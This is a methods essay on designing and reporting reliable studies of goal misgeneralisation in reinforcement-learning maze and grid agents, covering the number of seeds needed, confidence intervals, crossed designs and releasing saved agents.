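Some reported cases of goal misgeneralisation in other environments may be failures of a different kind. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes a case in DistShift, a small grid game where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Marton used a decision tree as the policy instead of a neural network, so that people could read the agent's rules directly.

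The tree's output depends on the squares close to the agent. It learned to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. These two rules were enough to reach the goal in every training episode. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

Marton presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but the label is doubtful. In their CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck as a failure of capability. A rule that depends only on nearby squares also resembles what their formal definition calls a device. The tree shows that the agent had not learned the intended task, but not that it could competently pursue a different goal in the new levels.

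The number of runs is also small. Marton's general performance scores average five training runs with five test episodes each, but the case study presents a single tree. Marton says other kinds of policy behave the same way but gives no figures. For the retraining with the goal and lava in random places, Marton again presents one tree, which solved the randomised levels.

A better test would move the goal and the lava but leave a clear route to the top right corner. An agent that avoided the lava in its new position and went past the goal to the corner would show goal misgeneralisation, but one that got stuck on the way would not.

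## How to design and report a reliable study

Evidence about a training procedure has to come from new training runs, and each run takes a lot of compute. A reliable study has to train enough agents to support its claims, and its tests have to measure what the researchers think they measure.

Researchers have written about reliability in reinforcement learning since at least 2017, mostly with average reward in mind. Much of their advice suits studies of goal misgeneralisation, but following some of it would hide the behaviour they are meant to detect.

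### The training run as the unit of analysis

Suppose a team trains K agents with different seeds, tests each in M episodes and averages all the preference scores. The variance of that average is

σ_B²/K + σ_W²/(K × M),

where σ_B is the standard deviation between the runs' true scores and σ_W² is the variance of a single episode's outcome within a run. An episode counts as 1 or 0, so σ_W² is at most 0.25. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

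The spread between runs would be 0.3 if half of the agents always sought the gem, half always sought the line, and accidental contact turned those preferences into scores of 0.8 and 0.2. With five agents (K = 5) each tested in 1,000 mazes (M = 1,000), the variance is 0.09/5 + 0.25/5,000, and the standard error is about 0.13. Testing each agent in 10,000 mazes instead barely changes the standard error. Training 20 agents and testing each in 250 mazes halves it to about 0.07, using the same 5,000 episodes as the first design.

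Treating the 5,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.007, which is 19 times too small. The same mistake explains how Mendi and Bent could find a significant effect in every run even though its direction changed with the seed, because a test on individual episodes accounts only for the variation within a run.

About 30 test episodes per run are enough to make the variance from sampling episodes a tenth of the variance between runs. Describing individual agents takes more, because 30 episodes leave a chance error of up to 18 percentage points either way. Testing takes little computing time compared with training, so 1,000 episodes per agent is a sensible default. Beyond that, the computing time is better used for new runs.

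A researcher can estimate the two parts together by calculating one score per run and dividing the standard deviation of the K scores by √K. This assumes that each run gets its own sample of levels. If all agents face the same levels, an unrepresentative set shifts all their scores together, and training more agents does not remove this error. With 1,000 levels, the standard error from this shift is at most about 0.016.

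In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016, although the algorithm and settings were identical. This shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do, because the paper reports only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

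### What a given number of runs can show

The table gives three consequences of the number of runs. The second column uses the spread of 0.3 from the example and assumes roughly normal scores, so it is only a rough guide when agents split into two groups. The third column is a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the true share of runs that misgeneralise.

| Runs | 95% interval around the mean preference | Lower bound if every run misgeneralises | Chance of missing a behaviour that 10% of runs learn |
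|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.75 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | ±0.37 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | ±0.21 | 74% | 35% |
| 30 | ±0.11 | 90% | 4% |
| 100 | ±0.06 | 97% | Below 0.01% |

If all three runs in a study misgeneralise, the lower bound on the misgeneralisation rate is about 37 per cent, because at that rate all three would do so with probability 0.37³, or about 5 per cent. Such a result is therefore compatible with a procedure that usually produces the intended goal.

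*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives 95 per cent intervals for the chance that a new seed will succeed. The interval is 92.9 to 100 per cent when all 50 seeds succeeded, and 0 to 7.1 per cent when none did. Few papers on goal misgeneralisation give such an interval, although calculating one requires only the number of successful and failed runs.

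The count needs a rule for classifying each run. For the simplified maze, a team might count a run as misgeneralising if its corrected preference for the gem exceeds 75 per cent and it reaches an object in fewer than 10 steps on average. Other cut-offs are defensible, but the team has to choose its cut-offs before looking at the scores.

Rare behaviour takes far more runs to detect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that one of 512 agents strongly preferred colour, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.005 to 1.1 per cent for the true rate. A team would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-500 outcome at least once, since 0.998 to the power of 1,500 is about 0.05.

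Comparing two training procedures also takes many runs. *What Broke & Why* calculates that, when the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05, each procedure needs 16 seeds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. By the same formula, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between maze agents, a team would need 36 runs per procedure to detect a remedy that shifts the average preference by 20 points.

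A comparison of three treated and three untreated agents cannot reach significance at the conventional 0.05 level. Even if all the untreated agents misgeneralise and none of the treated agents does, Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four agents in each group, the same clean separation gives 0.03.

Sharing seeds between procedures can reduce these numbers. If the treated and untreated agents start from the same weights and receive the same levels, the researcher can analyse the difference within each pair, which cancels out the random variation the two runs share. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend this pairing in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, and the study with 50 seeds used it. The gain depends on how similar the paired runs remain, and two agents that soon receive different experience may have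 little in common by the end of training.

### Advice written for average return

Most of the literature on reliability concerns *return*, the total reward an agent earns in an episode. Higher return is better, and a developer who plans to train many agents may reasonably care about the average. But averaging agents' preferences can hide a split between agents that seek different goals.

Studies that measure return have the same problem in a milder form. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents on each of five Atari games and recorded 100 test games per agent. In one game, the mean score of one algorithm's agents was among their least common scores, because the same network sometimes scored high and sometimes low. In Space Invaders, the score distribution had two peaks only when the researchers combined the scores of all ten agents.

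An average preference of 50 per cent for the gem could mean that every agent chooses it in half of the mazes, or that half of the agents always choose it and the other half never do. Testing any one agent for long enough would reveal the behaviour in the first case, but in the second it would not show how the other agents behave.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues did the most to make researchers report uncertainty, with their 2021 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate ordinary papers. Published scores were well above or below what a typical sample would give, and one algorithm was probably better than another, although its own paper had ranked it lower. Estimating the median score on these games reliably took closer to 50 or 100 runs, more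 than the 20 or 30 commonly believed to be enough.

Their general advice to report an interval instead of a single number and to publish the result of every run also applies to goal misgeneralisation experiments, but two of their specific tools do not.

The *interquartile mean* discards the highest and lowest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It works well across many games, where a few extreme scores would otherwise dominate, but it can hide a minority of agents that behave differently. If 80 of 100 maze agents score 0.8 for the gem and 20 score 0.2, the mean is 0.68 but the interquartile mean is 0.8, because all 20 low-scoring agents fall in the discarded lowest quarter. Patterson and colleagues make a similar objection even for return. In nearly every environment they tested, the algorithm DQN occasionally failed catastrophically, and discarding those runs would hide a property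 of the algorithm.

The other is the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing runs, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. Agarwal and colleagues themselves found that its intervals are too narrow with three runs. With a count of misgeneralising runs, it can fail completely. If all three runs misgeneralise, every new sample contains only misgeneralising runs, so the interval is 100 to 100 per cent. The exact calculation in the table avoids this.

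*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, concludes that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks. Its 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. Five seeds may be enough to estimate average return, but they can be too few to study preferences, because five runs would miss a behaviour that one agent in five learns about a third of the time.

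An interval can also be narrow by luck. Patterson and colleagues describe a task in which about 5 per cent of DQN runs do very badly. A sample of ten runs will include no bad runs about 60 per cent of the time, and the researcher will then overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. In their example, most standard methods for calculating an interval gave one that missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough to reveal the variation.

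Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to what a study of preferences needs, because they measure how much runs differ rather than how precisely their average is known. They trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks with two algorithms, one of which was PPO. Only about 32 per cent of the resulting sets of scores showed no significant departure from a normal distribution in a statistical test. In one task, 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, and all the failed runs scored more than one standard deviation from the mean.

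They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and drawing the learning curve of every run. Drawing every run is equally useful for studying preferences, but the percentile range is less so, because a population split into groups at 0.2 and 0.8 has nearly the same range as one spread evenly between those values. The range also omits behaviour found in fewer than 5 per cent of agents at either end of the distribution.

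Henderson and colleagues call for more significance tests, whereas Agarwal and colleagues advise against them because dividing results into significant and non-significant invites misreading. Intervals seem the better choice here. If all three runs in a study misgeneralise, an interval of 37 to 100 per cent for the rate of misgeneralisation describes the result fairly, and a p-value would add nothing to it.

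The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". That description is right for claims about an algorithm, but too harsh when a study only aims to show that a failure can happen.

### Checking what the test measures

More runs do not help if the study measures the wrong thing. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimming robot that could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve looked like successful training, and only a video revealed the problem. They recommend publishing demonstrations of the behaviour as well as the returns, and the same advice applies to studies of goal misgeneralisation.

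A reliable study should also measure capability and preference separately and plot every run as a point, with one measure on each axis. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this for all their agents. From their plots, readers can distinguish a capable agent that chooses the gem from one that wanders into it, which they could not do from two separate averages.

The capability score depends on when the experimenter ends an unsuccessful episode. Suppose an otherwise capable agent gets stuck in 2 per cent of levels and averages about 14 steps with a 500-step limit. Lowering the limit to 100 would cut its average to about 6. Patterson and colleagues found that short limits made an algorithm look both better and more consistent than it was. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by reporting the share of levels in which the agent reached nothing, along with the median number of steps in the others.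 Brown and Young recorded "neither object" as a separate outcome, perhaps for this reason.

Testing with an invisible object, as in the CoinRun and yellow-line experiments, measures how often an agent touches an object by accident. If c is that rate, s is the preference score, and both objects are equally easy to touch by accident, the agent heads for the object being scored in a share (s − c)/(1 − 2c) of episodes. A score of 0.80 means the agent always heads for that object when c is 0.20, but does so in about 88% of episodes when c is 0.10. The rate is worth measuring for every agent on the same levels as the main test, which takes no new training.

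The objects also have to appear in the image the agent receives, which they often did not in the original yellow-line mazes. A simple program can check this by drawing each test level twice, once with the object and once without, shrinking both pictures and counting the pixels that differ. Counting separately for each colour channel would also reveal an object visible in fewer channels than the other. The team can then exclude faulty levels by a fixed rule or, better, correct the drawings before training.

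### Separating the possible causes

A red line and a yellow gem differ in colour, shape, number of colour channels and contrast with the background, so an agent's choice between them can't be attributed to any one of these differences. A full crossing separates them by using every combination. The smallest useful version crosses two single-channel colours with two shapes, giving four training goals.

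| Training goal | Objects in the test | Choice of an agent that follows colour | Choice of an agent that follows shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Red gem, blue line | Red gem | Blue line |
| Blue gem | Red gem, blue line | Blue line | Red gem |
| Red gem | Red line, blue gem | Red line | Blue gem |
| Blue line | Red line, blue gem | Blue gem | Red line |

The agents trained on a red line and those trained on a blue gem face the same test, but following colour leads the first group to the red gem and the second to the blue object. If red gems are simply easier to notice, the first group's preference for colour will look stronger than it is and the second group's will look weaker. Averaging the two groups cancels this bias. With only one training goal, researchers could not distinguish the bias from a preference.

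Adding a second background doubles the number of combinations to eight. Running each combination ten times makes 80 runs, which would take about 53 hours of computing at the simplified maze's 40 minutes per run. Brown and Young used more combinations of colour and shape, with 12 goals, but they did only one run per goal and did not vary the background.

Positions need the same treatment, which takes almost no extra work here. The team can test each level twice, swapping the two objects the second time. An agent that always goes to the nearer object, or always towards the top right, will then score close to 50 per cent, however unbalanced the levels are.

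The choice of levels still affects the size of any preference, because a saved agent's success rate can change greatly with the layout. A study should state the rule that produced its test levels, including maze sizes and any exclusions, and give results by distance as well as overall. Another team can then recalculate the overall rate for its own mix of levels.

A crossed design can separate only the explanations its designer thought of. For every proxy goal it proposes, a study should therefore list rival explanations that fit the training data and include a test in which they predict different behaviour. In the corner maze, for example, an agent might seek the top right corner, move up and right whenever it can, or get as far as possible from its start. If it starts in the bottom left, all three lead it to the top right corner. If it starts in the top left instead, an agent that seeks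 distance should head for the bottom right. Walls that force a detour down and to the left would help separate an agent that seeks the corner from one that has only learned directions.

### Looking for unusual agents

Patterson and colleagues warn against running an experiment without a hypothesis and then searching for a measure that makes the result look good. Exploration is still valuable, because without it researchers would not have found the colour-seeking Agent-439.

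Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared 512 agents on 11 tests, which gives 5,632 preference scores. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 280 of these would differ significantly from 50 per cent by chance even if no agent had a preference. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, a score from 1,000 levels has to fall below about 43 per cent or above about 57 per cent to count as significant. Agent-439 easily meets this stricter threshold, but the apparent cycle of preferences in Agent-6406 does not.

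The correction accounts for noise in the test levels, but estimating how often a behaviour occurs still requires agents that were not used in the search. Before looking at any agents, the researcher can set aside half of them for this estimate and use the first 256 for exploration. The researcher then writes down an exact definition of each unusual behaviour, such as "prefers the white gem to the yellow line in at least 75 per cent of levels and averages fewer than 10 steps", and counts how many of the other 256 agents meet it. If none do, the true rate is probably below about 1.2 per cent.

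Selecting agents by their scores causes a related bias. Clary and colleagues explain that the best of several noisy scores is usually too high, so a second test of the same agent tends to give a less extreme result. Anyone who selects the most extreme agent for closer study should retest it on new levels before reporting how extreme it is.

Failed runs belong in the report too. Patterson and colleagues advise against dropping a run that goes wrong or replacing it with another seed. In a preference study, an agent that never learned to cross the maze provides little evidence about goals, but readers need to know whether this happened in 1 out of 100 runs or in 30.

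### Code, settings and saved agents

Henderson and colleagues compared several implementations of the same algorithms with the same settings and found large differences in performance, due to details that papers often leave out. Patterson and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to reproduce a well-known comparison involving the algorithm Soft Actor-Critic. They followed the published description but used 30 runs instead of the original 5, and got a lower average performance and a wider spread.

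The original code contained an option, not mentioned in the paper, that makes the agent act at random for its first 10,000 steps. Turning it on brought the replication's average close to the published one, but the spread was still wider. Keeping only the best 5 of the replication's 30 runs gave the closest match to the published figure. This does not prove that the original team selected its runs, since 5 runs can look consistent by luck. If the paper had included every run and the full settings, readers would not have to guess how the result was produced.

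Publishing the seed does not replace publishing the agent. Agarwal and colleagues note that graphics processors and machine-learning software can introduce randomness that a fixed seed may not control. A second run with Agent-439's seed might therefore produce an ordinary agent. Agarwal and colleagues also object to fixing seeds as a cure for unreliable results, because what matters is whether the results would hold with different seeds.

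Other researchers can use saved agents to run tests that the original team did not think of. The independent analyses of the corner-maze networks were possible only because those networks were available. Storage is hardly an obstacle, because a network with 3.5 million weights takes up about 14 megabytes, so 500 of them would fit in 7 gigabytes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek released their code, and Brown and Young released code and data. The most useful release would contain the agents, the test levels, the outcome of every episode and the versions of all the software.

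### Simple environments and rich ones

At the speeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek report, 1,000 hours on one graphics processor would be enough to train 25 agents in the original mazes or 1,500 in the simplified one. Simpler environments allow many more runs, which several of the checks above require.

One objection is that runs in a small maze with plain colours may not be worth doing, because such a maze does little to make a network learn what a line or a gem looks like in general. The agent may instead settle on a crude rule about pixel values. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concede this, and expect more complex agents that learn from images to show a real preference between colour and shape, even though their own agents did not. Results might also depend less on the seed if richer training left fewer solutions that fit equally well.

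Patterson and colleagues defend the use of small environments that isolate a single issue. Their example is Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem that shows how a standard learning method can diverge. It doesn't need to resemble real tasks, because its purpose is to refute a general assumption. The simplified maze can likewise refute the assumption that one training run is representative of a training procedure, but it cannot show how much runs vary in a driving simulator or a language model.

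They also reject the excuse that a proper experiment would cost too much. They argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research instead of publishing a study of one rat. The comparison is persuasive for claims about what a training procedure usually does, but less so for first demonstrations.

Researchers can therefore choose an environment to suit the claim they are testing. If all 25 agents in the original mazes misgeneralised, the lower bound on the true share would be about 89 per cent, which is enough to show that most runs misgeneralise. But 25 agents would be nearly useless for finding a behaviour that occurs once in 500 runs. A team could use the simple maze to find tests on which the agents behave differently, write down a prediction, and then check it with 20 or 30 runs in a richer environment. If the prediction failed, restoring the textures, the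 dead ends and the larger mazes one at a time would show which simplification mattered.

Faster software makes the choice easier. The rebuilt corner maze runs fast enough to train 1,500 agents in 1,000 hours, each for as long as in the original experiments, but it represents the maze as grids of ones and zeros, so it can't be used to study colour. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more computing power will solve the general problem, because researchers tend to use it for more demanding tasks as soon as they can.

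Simplifying an environment also gives its designer many chances to influence the result. Patterson and colleagues warn that people who adjust an environment until their algorithm works have tuned the task to the algorithm. A researcher could likewise change the maze until goal misgeneralisation appears. Readers could judge how much adjustment the result needed if the team reported the versions that did not produce the failure and how many agents it trained in each.
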